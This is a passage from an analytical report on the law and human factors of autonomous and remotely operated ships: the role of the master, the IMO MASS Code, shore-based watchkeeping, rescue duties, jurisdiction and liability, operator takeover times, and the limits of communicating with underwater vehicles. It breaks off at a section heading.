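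The two sets of rules differ too little to support his argument. Article 94 lists the master among the measures that States must take "to ensure safety at sea", so the master is there for safety too. The master is still compulsory, because the article leaves flag States no freedom to substitute something they consider equally safe. But this safety purpose weakens the step from a human master to *meaningful* human control. Article 94 requires a qualified person in charge, but not that this person know what the ship is doing at every moment or be able to intervene within a given time, so a ship still has a master even if it loses its satellite link for six hours.

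### Remote controllers and programmers as masters

Even if the principle exists, its effect depends on who can be a master. Mandrioli points out that if only control from on board is meaningful, both remotely controlled ships without crews and fully autonomous ships are unlawful. If the person in control can be anywhere, remotely controlled ships are lawful but fully autonomous ones are not. If writing the software counts as control, even fully autonomous ships are lawful.

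Most of the writers he surveys, including Baughen, Klein, Pritchett and a CMI working group, accept a master ashore. He names Schelin and Van Hooydonk as opponents. The MASS Code, which the IMO adopted after he wrote, takes the majority view.

The idea that the programmer could count as the ship's master has much less support. Mandrioli attributes it to "some authors" but cites only Coito, who raised it as a hypothesis. Mandrioli objects that it would make the principle meaningless, since every autonomous ship has software that somebody wrote.

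There are also practical objections to treating the programmer as master. Article 94 calls for qualifications in seamanship and navigation, which few programmers have. Someone who wrote collision-avoidance software for a supplier three years ago doesn't command the ships that use it, and if writing it made that person master, one programmer could be master of fifty ships. A programmer with a master's certificate could take charge of a ship from an operations centre, but would then be its master because of that job. The Code rules out programmers in any other role as master, because it expects the master to have the means to intervene.

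Mandrioli considered the meaning of human control at sea an entirely open question because States had taken no position on it. States have since adopted a text that assumes every autonomous ship has a human master. Although the text is voluntary, it is some evidence of their views.

### When an office counts as part of the bridge

The STCW convention is the most serious obstacle to command from shore. Regulation VIII/2 requires the officer in charge of a navigational watch to be physically present on the bridge or in a directly associated location, such as the chartroom. On an ordinary reading, this excludes an officer on land.

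Section 14.1.3 of the IMO's Code offers a way round this by allowing a flag State to consider an operations centre to be "a directly associated location to the navigational bridge", or part of the machinery space. If it does, the centre is a permitted place from which an officer can keep the watch.

The clause is also protective, because its stated purpose is to ensure that the watchkeeping provisions of the STCW convention can apply to remote operators. The convention applies to seafarers serving on board ships, so remote operators might otherwise fall outside it. The watchkeeping provisions include rules on rest and on handing over a watch, which matter as much for operators in an office as for crew on a bridge.

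At the IMO in May 2026, one delegation argued that this clause and a related one on training should not change mandatory requirements such as those for bridge watchkeeping. It also said that States had too little experience of operations centres to decide whether a centre could count as associated with the bridge. It wanted to assess this during the experience-building phase. The working group kept both clauses anyway, according to the IMO committee's report.

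A voluntary code can't amend a treaty. States can change the STCW convention only through the convention's own procedure, and by its own terms the Code supplements other instruments and is subject to international law. But it can offer an interpretation of words already in the treaty. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters take account of later agreements between the parties about a treaty's meaning, and of later practice that shows such agreement.

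The Code is weak evidence of such an agreement because it leaves the choice to each flag State, and at least one delegation said the clause should not change the existing rules. In its 2014 judgment on Japanese whaling, the International Court of Justice accepted that non-binding resolutions could help interpret a treaty if States had adopted them by consensus. But it refused to treat resolutions that lacked Japan's support as an agreement between all the parties.

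The reading is also strained because an officer in the chartroom can return to the controls in a few steps. Supporters could answer that the rule is meant to ensure that the officer can see the surroundings and steer the ship, and that a well-equipped remote control centre allows more of this than a chartroom does. That argument is reasonable, but it holds only while the communications link works. Heavy rain can disrupt the link, whereas an officer in the chartroom does not need one to get back to the bridge.

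SOLAS already allows flag States to grant exemptions and accept equivalent arrangements, which makes it easier to reconcile with the Code. The Code provides for these exemptions and equivalents to be recorded on the ship's SOLAS certificates. It also calls for a "regulatory gap analysis" to accompany the ship's autonomous-ship certificate, so there should be a written record of where the existing rules do not fit the ship.

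### Whether other States have to accept it

A flag State that applies section 14.1.3 settles the question for its own certificates, but foreign governments may disagree with its reading. Under UNCLOS, ships have a right of innocent passage through other countries' territorial seas, and coastal States can impose their own manning rules on those ships only if the rules give effect to generally accepted international standards. A coastal State that wanted an officer on the bridge could argue that the STCW convention is such a standard, and the flag State would reply that its officer legally counts as being on the bridge.

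Governments have more freedom to set conditions for entering their ports. One State told the IMO in May that it reserved the right to regulate the entry of autonomous ships into its waters. The resolution adopting the Code urges governments to make it easier for compliant ships to operate, but lets them add measures necessary for safety within their own jurisdictions.

Friedman adds that an autonomous ship's sensors might, even unintentionally, gather information that affects a coastal State's security and so make the ship's passage no longer innocent. Conventional ships also carry radar and cameras, so the concern applies to them too. It would be more serious if a ship streamed detailed images of a naval base to an office in a rival country.

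### Rescue by a ship with nobody on board

Article 98 of UNCLOS obliges flag States to require the masters of their ships to help people in danger of being lost at sea, and to go to the rescue of those in distress as fast as possible. The duty applies only so far as the master can reasonably be expected to act and can do so without serious danger to the ship, its crew or its passengers. SOLAS regulation V/33 contains a similar duty, and a master who does not respond must record the reason in the ship's log.

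In 2025, the IMO's safety committee agreed that uncrewed ships should be capable of assisting people in distress and should have a plan for doing so, Marine Link reported. The decision counters an argument owners might have made, that nobody could reasonably expect an uncrewed ship to rescue anyone.

Chapter 21 of the IMO's Code puts this decision into practice. The master should comply with the SOLAS duties, and both the ship and the operations centre should have a plan specific to that ship. People should be able to use the rescue equipment safely without a crew. The ship should be able to accommodate survivors until they reach a place of safety and should give them a way to talk to the centre.

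Suppose a yacht sinks ten miles from an uncrewed cargo ship, leaving four people in a life raft. The coastguard calls the operations centre, and the master ashore diverts the ship. It can shelter the raft from the wind, light the area and report the raft's position. Survivors strong enough to climb might use a ladder the master lowers remotely. Anyone unconscious or too cold to grip it would have to wait for another vessel, whereas a crew might have launched a boat or gone down to help.

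The master has done what the ship can do, which may be all that Article 98 requires. But the owner decided what the ship can do, and the Code does not specify how much rescue equipment is enough. If flag States accept very little equipment, uncrewed ships could meet the legal duty while replacing crewed ships that would have saved more people. On the other hand, a master with no crew to endanger has one fewer reason to avoid a rescue in bad weather.

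Software could detect a distress signal and change course by itself, but it could not fulfil the duty to assist, because that duty falls on the master and somebody has to judge whether a rescue is reasonable or whether another ship is better placed. The difficult case is a ship that has lost its link to its master, who may not know about the people in distress, or may know and be unable to send the ship to them. Chapter 21 does not mention this case, but a flag State could require the ship to respond automatically until the link returns.

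### A master in another country

Suppose a Norwegian-flagged cargo ship is run from a centre in Singapore, and the master on duty there is Indian. The ship sinks a fishing boat on the high seas, and two people drown.

Article 94 requires Norway to exercise jurisdiction over the ship and its master. On a conventional ship the master is aboard, so officials who board the ship can question the master and collect the evidence. Here the master and much of the evidence are in Singapore, where Norwegian officials can't search an office or arrest anyone without Singapore's consent.

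Under Article 97 of UNCLOS, only the flag State or a person's State of nationality may prosecute the master or anyone else in the service of the ship after a collision on the high seas. This rule can be read in two ways, neither obviously wrong. Read literally, it allows Norway or India to bring charges but not Singapore, where the master is. Singapore could argue that the drafters were thinking of people at sea, and that it may therefore prosecute negligence in an office on its own soil.

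If the accident happened in another country's territorial sea, that country could detain the ship, but would find nobody on board to arrest.

The IMO's Code gives the flag State some administrative power over a foreign centre. The flag State, or an organisation it recognises, surveys the centre before issuing its certificate for each ship. Logged data should be detailed enough to reconstruct the ship's operations, including remote ones, and investigators should receive them on request. The threat of losing a certificate will probably influence a company that wants to stay in business, but it won't bring back a master who has left the country. The data also need to be kept for only 30 days, which is short if nobody notices the damage at once, as may happen with a seabed cable.

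Handovers also complicate responsibility. Suppose the master in Singapore passed the ship to a colleague in Rotterdam eight minutes before the collision. Under the Code, only the second master was responsible for the ship when it collided, although the first may have chosen the course or left something out of the briefing. A fair investigation would examine both masters' conduct and whether the company had allowed enough time for the handover. The handover also placed the responsible master under a different country's jurisdiction mid-voyage.

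### Who pays for the damage

The Code does not specify who is liable. Schuler (2026) reports in *IMO Adopts First-Ever Global Rules for Autonomous Ships* that the IMO's earlier review of its treaties left several questions unresolved, including liability for autonomous decisions, the master's legal role and the responsibilities of remote operators.

Existing law covers the easier cases. If the remote master was negligent, the master's employer will usually have to pay, as it would for a master on board. The 1992 convention on oil pollution liability makes a tanker's owner pay for an oil spill without proof of fault, with a few exceptions, and blocks most claims against the crew and others who work for the ship.

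Liability for collisions is harder to settle. Under the 1910 convention on collisions, a ship at fault is liable for the damage, but if the collision was an accident or its cause remains in doubt, each side bears its own losses. If the software made a mistake that nobody could have foreseen, and the developer, the company and the master had all taken proper care, a court might treat the error as the ship's fault. If the court instead required a person to have been negligent, the fishing crew's families could receive nothing under the convention.

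One State suggested in the IMO's May debate that ships with more autonomy might be subject to strict liability, under which the owner pays regardless of fault. This would compensate the families without requiring anyone to find a culprit, which fits Königs's separation of compensation from blame. But it would need a test of which ships qualify, and the Code does not provide one. A workable alternative would be to apply strict liability when the function that caused the accident was autonomous at the time.

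Developers' liability is uncertain. Under the Code, software should be auditable and traceable to those who develop, deploy or operate it, and these parties should have mechanisms to ensure accountability. This would help a claimant identify the supplier, but whether the claimant can sue depends on national law. Shipowners can usually cap their total liability under a 1976 convention, which extends the cap to people for whose acts the owner is responsible. An independent software company may not qualify, and could then face larger claims than the shipowner.

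### The IMO Legal Committee's slow start

The IMO's Legal Committee is the natural place to resolve these questions, but it has done little more than list them. In March 2025, it discussed compliance with UNCLOS, rescue duties and jurisdiction over operations centres, according to *IMO LEG112 2025* (2025), a summary by the international shipowners' association BIMCO. The joint working group that had dealt with the master's role had by then finished its work and recommended meeting again only on request. The committee also agreed to align its timetable with the safety committee's, as IMO's *Legal Committee, 112th session (LEG 112)* (2025) records.

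The IMO's Legal Committee adopted a revised timetable in April 2026 but turned down a proposal to set up a working group on autonomous ships at its next session. LISCR's *LEG 113 meeting summary* (2026), from the company that runs Liberia's ship registry, says the committee thought it premature to do so until the safety committee had made more progress on the Code. One speaker warned that autonomous ships must not weaken the legal link between a ship and its flag State. The safety committee adopted the Code in May 2026, which removed the Legal Committee's main reason for waiting.

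### What would settle the dispute

Article 94 and the Code both point to a human master, so the main legal dispute is about where the master may be. The clearest solution would be to amend the STCW convention to allow watchkeeping from shore, with conditions on the communications link and the operator's workload.

The mandatory code will not achieve this by itself. MarineLink reports that the IMO plans to consider a new SOLAS chapter for it. The chapter would make the requirement for a human master binding under SOLAS. It would also affect how Article 94 of UNCLOS is read, because UNCLOS requires flag States to follow generally accepted international rules. But STCW and COLREG are separate treaties, so States would still have to amend them or agree on how to read them.

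States may settle the question sooner through practice. If flag States certify cargo ships with masters ashore, and port States admit them without protest, the view that an operations centre can count as part of the bridge will become much harder to challenge. The Reach Remote 1's work between Britain and Norway is an early example, but it is a small inspection vessel and so only a modest precedent for a container ship. Governments would have to take a position if a major port refused entry to a cargo ship because it had no officer on the bridge, or if a court had to rule on the point after a collision.

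States probably need a separate agreement on jurisdiction over shore centres. States that host the centres would have to preserve evidence for foreign investigators, settle who may prosecute a remote master and let flag States inspect the centres.

A court might have to decide whether a master ashore who had 90 seconds to prevent a collision was really in charge of the ship. The treaties do not specify how much time is enough, so the court would need evidence of what remote operators can do in 90 seconds.

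## Whether a remote operator can step in in time

The time available to a remote operator starts when a danger first becomes detectable, even if nobody has noticed it. Suppose two ships approach head-on at 12 knots each, closing at 24 knots. If they detect each other at six nautical miles, they will collide in 15 minutes. A company might want its ship to start turning before the ships are two miles apart, which gives the operator ten minutes. Small boats are harder to detect at a distance. If a ship first detects one a mile away and they are closing at 20 knots, they will collide in three minutes.

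| | Two ships head-on | Ship and small boat |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at detection | 6 nautical miles | 1 nautical mile |
| Closing speed | 24 knots | 20 knots |
| Time to collision | 15 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Time reserved for the turn | 5 minutes | 1 minute |
| Time left for the operator | 10 minutes | 2 minutes |

The one minute for turning away from the small boat is an assumption, and a large ship would probably need longer. In the time left, the operator has to notice the danger, understand it, decide what to do and send the command. Johnsen and Park estimate that people typically need two to ten minutes to deal with an unexpected situation. The first encounter leaves just enough time for that, but in the second only the fastest operators would respond in time.

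Better sensors may therefore help more than operators who react faster. If the ship detected the small boat at two miles instead of one, the operator would have five minutes to step in instead of two.

### How long people take to take over

Masters of conventional ships already take over at short notice when an officer calls them to the bridge. For *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues asked 47 master mariners how long they needed to get there and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. The average answer was 2.9 minutes in an emergency and 6.1 minutes for a routine call. For their most stressful call, the masters reported taking 3.1 minutes on average and having 8.1 minutes available. But the longest answer for an emergency was ten minutes, and a company has to plan for slow responses as well as average ones.

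These figures come from memory and describe a master's job, not a remote operator's. A remote operator is probably already at the controls and doesn't have to walk to the bridge, but a master can look out of the window and gets a briefing from an officer who has been watching the traffic. The briefing seems to matter a lot. In the most stressful situations, 27 of 37 masters found the officer's handover effective, while only 18 found the bridge alarms effective. An operator working alone ashore would have no officer to brief them and would have to start with the alarms.

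A faster response isn't necessarily better. In *Features of the time required by navigator to respond*, Konishi, Fuchi and colleagues (2025) suddenly gave students, officers and captains control of a simulated ship that was heading for a collision. The participants couldn't see the display until the scenario began. Among those who avoided the collision, the students and officers acted fairly quickly to gain time and distance, because they thought they had too little time to understand the situation. The captains took longer because they gathered more information first. If a test measured only the time until someone first used the controls, the captains would score worst, even though their approach also worked.

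The most relevant experiment on remote supervision comes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU). Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, had 32 people supervise simulated vessels and varied five things:

- whether the participant was a navigator or a video gamer
- whether they had been watching for 5 or 30 minutes
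- whether they supervised one vessel or three
- whether they had 20 or 60 seconds to deal with the danger
- whether software helped them decide what to do

Each participant dealt with two emergencies. In the first, the software detected the problem and handed over control. In the second, the participant had to detect the problem and take over. Participants performed worse with three vessels, with less time and without the decision support. Longer monitoring affected boredom but made little difference to performance. Neither the gamers nor the navigators did better overall.

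The result on boredom offers limited reassurance because half an hour is a small part of a normal watch. The result for gamers does not show that remote operators can do without seafarers' qualifications, because the participants only had to handle short emergencies, and a navigator also has to prevent them.

The time limits were also much tighter than in either encounter in the table. At a closing speed of 20 knots, the gap between two vessels shrinks by about 200 metres in 20 seconds and 600 metres in a minute. The experiment is therefore most informative about small ferries in harbours and very late alerts. It does not show whether an operator with ten minutes would cope well with three ships.

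The experiment is also too small to show how the five factors combine, because they produce 32 combinations and each had only one participant. It can compare people who had decision support with people who didn't, but it can hardly show whether decision support is enough for someone who is supervising three vessels and has 20 seconds to step in.

### Tests on real vessels

NTNU's Shore Control Lab has also worked with the milliAmpere1, a small experimental ferry. Ocean Autonomy's *Situation awareness by design* describes a workstation that gives the operator a panoramic view and sound that seems to come from the right direction. Ole Andreas Alsos, the lab's head, says the aim was to make operators feel connected to the ferry and able to act confidently. Confidence helps only if it is justified, so a test also needs to check whether confident operators are right about what is around them.

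*Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), a paper on spotting hazards with AI models that interpret images, reports a live trial in which five people overrode the milliAmpere1 from shore. A trial that small can't establish how long a typical operator needs to step in, let alone a slow one, but it can reveal a confusing button or missing information.

Costa and colleagues rehearsed a man-overboard emergency on an autonomous ferry using a dummy in a life vest. The remote centre raised the alarm and held the ferry in position, while a passenger threw a lifebuoy and others kept the dummy in sight. The exercise was useful for testing how a remote centre, passengers and rescuers might work together. But it did not test whether an operator would notice an unexpected fall in the dark, because the participants knew the scenarios in advance and had good visibility, light winds and almost no traffic.

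Lynch (2025), in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, interviewed people who operate uncrewed vessels and predicted the mistakes they might make. To predict these mistakes, Lynch broke down an environmental survey run from a remote centre into small steps and looked for errors that the design might encourage at each one. Designers can use this method before a centre exists, but it does not measure how often people make the errors or how long they take to recover.

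Lynch also studied the crash of an uncrewed aircraft during a landing attempt, comparing what the crew did with what they were supposed to do. *What factors may influence decision-making* (2022), an earlier review that became part of the thesis, had examined aircraft because its authors knew of no autonomous ship accident they could study. Remote operators of both aircraft and ships lose the physical feel of the vehicle, but aircraft operators have less time to decide because aircraft move much faster. The comparison may therefore make remote ship operation look harder than it is.

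Even a fast and well-informed operator cannot intervene without a connection. The Dutch maritime research institute MARIN examined remote navigation on inland waterways and considered a total loss of the data link a critical risk. It concluded that a competent operator must stay in the wheelhouse unless the vessel has a reliable fallback, such as software that can hold a safe position or course. That seems right for canals, where a vessel may be seconds from hitting the bank.

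### How much the screen should explain

An operator who knows what the software is about to do should find it easier to decide whether to intervene. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues tested this in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*. They showed 34 navigators 16 traffic situations in which software was avoiding collisions and groundings, and compared four displays that revealed different amounts about the software's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and data.

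Displays that showed more information improved the navigators' situational awareness without adding to their mental workload. But when a display included the software's reasoning, the navigators took longer to understand its decisions and plans. Complex traffic also slowed them down, whichever display they had. Fuller displays helped them understand the software's reasoning in complex traffic. Van de Merwe and colleagues recommend such displays in general but urge caution where time is short.

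This is good evidence that explanations help people understand, but it doesn't show that they help people take over, because the navigators only had to interpret the display. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe's thesis, calls transparency an important prerequisite for safe supervision, which is reasonable, though transparency doesn't guarantee safe supervision.

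The best display probably depends on how much time is left. With ten minutes left, an operator could usefully check which ships the software has detected and which collision rule it is applying. With two minutes left, the operator mainly needs to see the danger, the planned turn and the time remaining.

*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) proposes a system that would make such adjustments automatically by estimating the operator's mental state and choosing what to explain and when. The review covers 100 studies and finds that unsafe actions by operators are concentrated in handovers and emergencies. A display that changes by itself could confuse an operator at these moments, so the proposal needs testing under time pressure before a centre relies on it.

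The review also distinguishes two kinds of operator. Some keep assessing the situation and decide for themselves whether to take over, while others wait until the system prompts them. Waiting is less tiring, and one person could perhaps cover many ships this way, but it works only if the software detects situations it can't handle.

### When nobody noticed the danger

A remote pilot may contribute little to preventing a collision. In August 2024, a recreational boat travelling at about 20 knots on Lake Erie ran into a small uncrewed research craft belonging to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), and the boat's operator suffered minor injuries. According to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety*, the research craft's pilot was working from home and the craft's navigation cameras were off.

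The craft was in a "hold mode" at the time, which kept it in an area that recreational boats often crossed. This mode brought the craft back if it drifted more than 150 feet from a set position, while the pilot monitored it passively, according to Boating Industry's *NTSB Calls for Stronger Safety Standards for Uncrewed Surface Vessels* (2026). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, judged the monitoring insufficient and found that the craft had no proper lookout.

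Because the craft was almost stationary, the two vessels were closing at about 20 knots, as in the second encounter in the table. If the pilot had seen the boat a mile away, he or she would have had about three minutes to act. Moving 50 metres aside in one minute requires a speed of less than two knots, so an attentive pilot might have moved the craft clear. It is less certain that the cameras would have shown the boat early enough.

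Only a foot of the craft's hull showed above the water, in waves of about three feet, and the NTSB concluded that the boat's operator could not easily have seen it. In October 2026 it recommended making the craft easier to detect. It also told NOAA to match its monitoring to how autonomous each craft really is, given where and in what mode it is operating. This is sound because a craft that can only hold its position needs someone to keep watch on its behalf, however automated it appears.

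Accidents on crewed ships are relevant only to how people keep watch, but they show that people may fail to act even when they have enough time. In July 2026, the cargo ship Misje Verde, doing about 12 knots, overtook a family's small boat doing about seven on the west coast of Sweden. The ship sank the boat, killing a mother and her daughter. *Kaptenen och lotsen döms efter dödsolyckan utanför Tjörn* (NYHETERsto.se, 2026) reports that the boat was visible on the ship's radar for parts of the roughly 15 minutes before the collision. Neither the master nor the pilot on the bridge noticed it.

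The pilot was steering and thought the master was the lookout. The master believed they were both keeping watch, but he was doing paperwork for much of the voyage. An excavator on deck also restricted their view. A court found both men negligent, and The Maritime Executive's *Swedish Court Finds Captain and Pilot Negligent in Summer Boating Accident* reports that they planned to appeal. A remote centre could easily produce the same misunderstanding between a master and an operator, or between an operator and the software, and having time to step in does not help if each relies on the other to keep watch.

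The officer on watch may also be asleep. In May 2025, the container ship NCL Salten ran aground near Trondheim at about 16 knots and stopped seven metres from a cabin. The second officer was alone on watch and admitted falling asleep, according to gCaptain's *Second Officer Charged in Containership’s Grounding Near Norwegian Home*. The ship had an alarm to detect an inattentive officer, but The Maritime Executive's *Norway Confirms Bridge Alarms Were Turned Off Before Boxship Grounded* (2025) reports that inspectors confirmed it was off.

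The captain had forgotten to switch the alarm on. When he went off watch at midnight he took the key, so nobody else could activate it (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Grunnstøtingen på Byneset*). He told the court that a problem with the ship's cargo and draught had distracted him, and he received a 30-day suspended sentence (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Kapteinen dømt til 30 dagers betinget fengsel etter grunnstøtingen på Byneset*). The second officer, who faced a separate charge, still denied criminal negligence in July 2026 (NRK, *Kapteinen erkjenner straffskyld for grunnstøtingen i Trondheim*).

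The captain's lawyer argued that the ship was going so fast that it might have run aground even with the alarm on. This is plausible. A ship at 16 knots covers a mile in less than four minutes, so an alarm that checks on the officer every few minutes may go off too late in a fjord. A remote centre should have a similar alarm that starts automatically, and a second person who will hear it.

A competent person can also arrive too late to prevent an accident. The cruise ship Coral Adventurer ran onto a reef off Papua New Guinea in December 2025, after its chief mate lost track of its position during a series of turns in the dark. According to the Maritime Executive's *ATSB* (2026), a summary of the Australian investigators' preliminary report, the master came onto the bridge, saw shallow water ahead and gave a warning about 15 seconds before the ship struck. At 8.5 knots, the ship had about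 65 metres left to travel. The investigators had not yet reached conclusions about the cause, but the master clearly arrived too late to prevent the grounding, despite recognising the danger quickly.

### From one ship to several

There is some evidence so far that one attentive operator can take over one ship if the warning comes early, but the commercial case for remote centres often depends on one person supervising several ships. Park, Johnsen and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Remote Operations of Automated Passenger Ferries*, write that the 2023 launch of the ferry Estelle in Stockholm made it more urgent to set up a centre that could manage several vessels with fewer supervisors. Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, considers it likely that one operator will oversee several ships on long ocean crossings.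 Both are expectations about how companies will use the technology, and neither shows that an operator could cope with several ships.

There is little direct evidence on how many vessels one person can monitor. Veitch and colleagues found that participants performed worse with three vessels than with one, but under time limits of a minute or less. In *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, a student thesis from Leiden, 13 participants monitored one, three or six vessels. Each group had only four or five people, so one unusually good or bad participant could change the result. The thesis also notes the lack of research on this question.

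Evidence on supervising larger numbers of vessels has so far come mostly from imagined situations. The five people who overrode the milliAmpere1 were told to imagine they were responsible for ten ferries, but only one was real. MARIN put 12 naval professionals in a detailed simulation of a frigate accompanied by four uncrewed vessels and compared two ways of working. Such an exercise can improve how a team shares its work, but it can't show whether one person could do it all. Massterly's trial used three real ships, but bridge teams stayed on board.

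The more ferries an operator supervises, the more likely the operator is to be busy when one needs help. Suppose each ferry needs ten minutes of an operator's full attention once in an eight-hour shift, at a random time. When one ferry needs help, an operator with three ferries has about a 4% chance of already being busy with another. With ten ferries, the chance is about 17%. In the encounter with the small boat, even a short delay would use up the operator's two minutes.

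The real risk of overlap is probably higher, because problems can share a cause. Fog or a communications network failure can affect every ferry in a harbour at once. A centre could lower the risk by keeping a spare operator ready, staggering departures or having ferries wait at the quay when visibility is poor, but each of these measures would reduce the saving.

Fleet supervision makes most sense for ships that rarely need anyone to intervene, because one person can't look after many ships if their software often needs help. Supporters could point out that air traffic controllers handle many aircraft at once, but each airliner has pilots who fly it and can act if the controller is busy. A remote operator is in a similar position only if the ship's software is about as dependable as those pilots, in which case the operator's ability to step in matters less. Operators of ships that rarely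 need help will also get the least practice, and Porathe warns that they may lose their skills in this way.

### The measurement that would settle it

Researchers can already measure parts of the problem. In *Analysis of Situation Awareness of Remote Ship Operator Using Simulator*, Kawashima, Itoh and colleagues paused a simulation and asked participants what was happening and what would happen next. *A Systematic Analysis of Measurement Methods for Human Factors in Remote Shipping* (2026) calls for standardised tests and stresses the need to compare remote operators with navigators on site. But awareness alone isn't enough, because an operator can understand a danger and still act too late.

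The decisive experiment would measure the time from when a danger first becomes detectable to when the ship is on a safe course. Qualified operators would work full watches, including at night, supervising one, three or six ships. Dangers would appear occasionally and without warning. The software would sometimes raise an alert and sometimes miss the danger, leaving the operator to find it. On some watches, two ships would get into trouble at once.

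The researchers would record separately how long each operator took to notice, understand, decide and act. A designer could then see whether a centre needed better alarms, clearer displays or fewer ships per person. The researchers would also have to count unnecessary interventions, because an operator who takes over at every alert will never miss a real danger but may create new ones. Crews on a simulated bridge should face the same situations for comparison, since the MASS Code uses conventional ships as its standard of safety.

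The results should include the slowest response times as well as the average. If operators take three minutes on average but one in 20 takes eight, the average is misleading for an encounter that allows five minutes, because some operators would respond too late. Calculating a probability of failure for a safety case from these figures is a further step.

People in an experiment expect something to happen, so even full-length watches in a simulator would probably overstate how alert operators are at work. Companies could check this with unannounced drills on real ships in open water, with someone on board ready to stop the exercise. If operators with three ships still reached a safe course in time about as often as those with one, and about as often as a crew on the bridge, a flag State would have good grounds to approve three. If they did so only when the software warned them, approval should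 depend on how often the software fails to warn them.

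## What control is possible over a vehicle under water

Remote operators ashore depend on radio, by satellite or mobile network. Water absorbs radio waves, and *A Wearable Acoustic-Bluetooth Dual Model Communication-Based Real-Time Heart Rate Monitoring*, a paper on devices for swimmers, puts the limit of reliable communication in the usual radio bands at about ten metres. An autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) therefore loses its satellite link when it dives. It also loses GPS, which also uses radio, so its estimate of its position gradually gets worse.

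### What sound, light and cable can carry

*Towards Real-Time Interpolation for Enhanced AUV Deep Sea Mapping* (2025) gives rough maximum figures for the main kinds of link:

| Link | Data rate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Optical fibre in a tether | 10 terabits a second | 10,000 metres |
| Light without a cable | 100 megabits a second | 100 metres |
| Sound | 10 kilobits a second | 1,000 metres |
| Radio | 10 megabits a second | 1 metre |

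Sound can carry data much farther than a kilometre, but at a lower rate. *Implementation of Underwater Electric Field Communication* puts the limit at hundreds of bits a second over hundreds of kilometres. Sound also travels at different speeds in different layers of water, which can create blind zones. A vehicle may therefore be out of contact well within normal communication range.

Light can carry data quickly under water, but only over short distances. *108 m Underwater Wireless Optical Communication Using a 490 nm Blue VECSEL* reports a link of 108 metres, whereas *End-to-End Optical Propagation Modeling for Water-to-Air Channels* (2026) gives a few tens of metres as typical in clear water. Magnetic signals may cover some of the distances that light cannot. In *NemeSys*, Abdullah, Gupta and colleagues (2025) cite an antenna that achieved up to 36 kilobits a second over 730 metres.

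Suppose an AUV moving at three knots, about 1.5 metres a second, is 10 kilometres from its operators and has an acoustic link that carries 5 kilobits a second, an optimistic rate at that distance. Sound travels through water at about 1,500 metres a second, so a question and its answer take about 13 seconds, during which the AUV moves 20 metres. A one-megabyte image (eight million bits) takes about 27 minutes to send, and by then the AUV is 2.4 kilometres from where it took the picture.

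Compressing the image to 20 kilobytes would cut the time to about half a minute. The link cannot carry live video, because even poor video needs about 200 kilobits a second, 40 times the link's capacity. Abdullah and colleagues fit an order for a new task into 100 bits, which the same link would send in a fiftieth of a second. People can therefore give the vehicle an order much more easily than they can find out which order it needs.

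The thirteen-second delay alone is tolerable for a slow vehicle, because it is short compared with the two to ten minutes that Johnsen and Park think people need to deal with a surprise. But the low data rate and limited range rule out continuous supervision of most untethered vehicles.

### The forms of control that remain

| Form of control | What people can know | What they can change | How late |
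|---|---|---|---|
| Approving the mission plan | The route, the forecast and the vehicle's condition at launch | Anything, until launch | No changes after launch |
| Geographic and depth limits | Where the vehicle should stay | The limits, before a dive | The vehicle may detect a breach only when it surfaces |
| Timed surfacing | Its position, condition and data | The next dive | Usually hours |
| Abort command | Often only that something is wrong | Whether the mission continues | Seconds within acoustic range, otherwise never |
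| Loss-of-contact rule | What the vehicle should do next | The rule, while they still have contact | However long the rule allows, often hours |
| Acoustic status messages | Position, depth, battery level and faults | Nothing, unless they can also send commands | Seconds to minutes |
| Surface vessel as relay | The same, from much farther away | Simple tasks and settings | Seconds to minutes, while the relay is in range |
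| Tether | Live video and sensor readings | Every movement | Almost no delay |

Operators usually combine several of these. An AUV might follow an approved plan within a depth limit, send its position every few minutes and surface if it receives no signal for four hours.

### Plans that go out of date

Software can help people check a plan before they approve it. *Human-Machine Interfaces for Subsea Telerobotics* (2024) describes how the interface for MARES, an AUV, estimates a mission's length and duration and tests communications before launch. These checks should catch a route too long for the battery, but they can't catch a change in the surroundings after launch.

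*Autonomous underwater vehicle collision avoidance for under-ice exploration* (Pebody, 2008) describes how the British AUV Autosub-2 met a deep ridge of ice in August 2004 while returning from a 24-hour mission under Arctic sea ice. The ridge had drifted across the vehicle's route after the mission was planned, so no one could have marked it on the plan.

Underwater vehicles usually rely on onboard planning. *A Survey on Sensor-based Planning and Control for Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Vishwakarma, Bedmutha and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a global planner, which draws a route from existing maps, from a sensor-based planner, which keeps correcting that route using sonar and other readings. People who approve such a mission approve the rules for detours as well as the route, so they need to know how far the vehicle may stray and when it should abort the mission.

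The survey compares several ways of steering around obstacles. The simplest controllers react to errors and can't plan ahead for complex manoeuvres. Model predictive control, which repeatedly simulates the next stretch of the route, finds better paths but needs more computing power. Invariant-set controllers keep the vehicle in conditions from which it can always remain safe, though this may make it less agile in tight spaces. They are the best suited to control in advance, because engineers can define those conditions beforehand and try to prove that the vehicle will stay within them. But Vishwakarma and colleagues caution that this newer approach has yet to produce reliable results.

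Any such proof also depends on the sensors, because a geographic limit offers little protection if the vehicle's estimate of its position is wrong. The National Oceanography Centre's *Loss and return of Autosub 3* recounts how a faulty navigation sensor sent a later British AUV the wrong way. The vehicle hit the seabed in the Celtic Sea and became tangled in a discarded fishing net, and a ship recovered it a few weeks later.

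Depth limits are more dependable, because a pressure sensor measures depth directly. Position is harder to measure. If a vehicle cannot measure its speed over the seabed, an undetected current of half a knot will carry it 12 nautical miles in a day, which is the full width of a territorial sea.

### Gliders that surface every few hours

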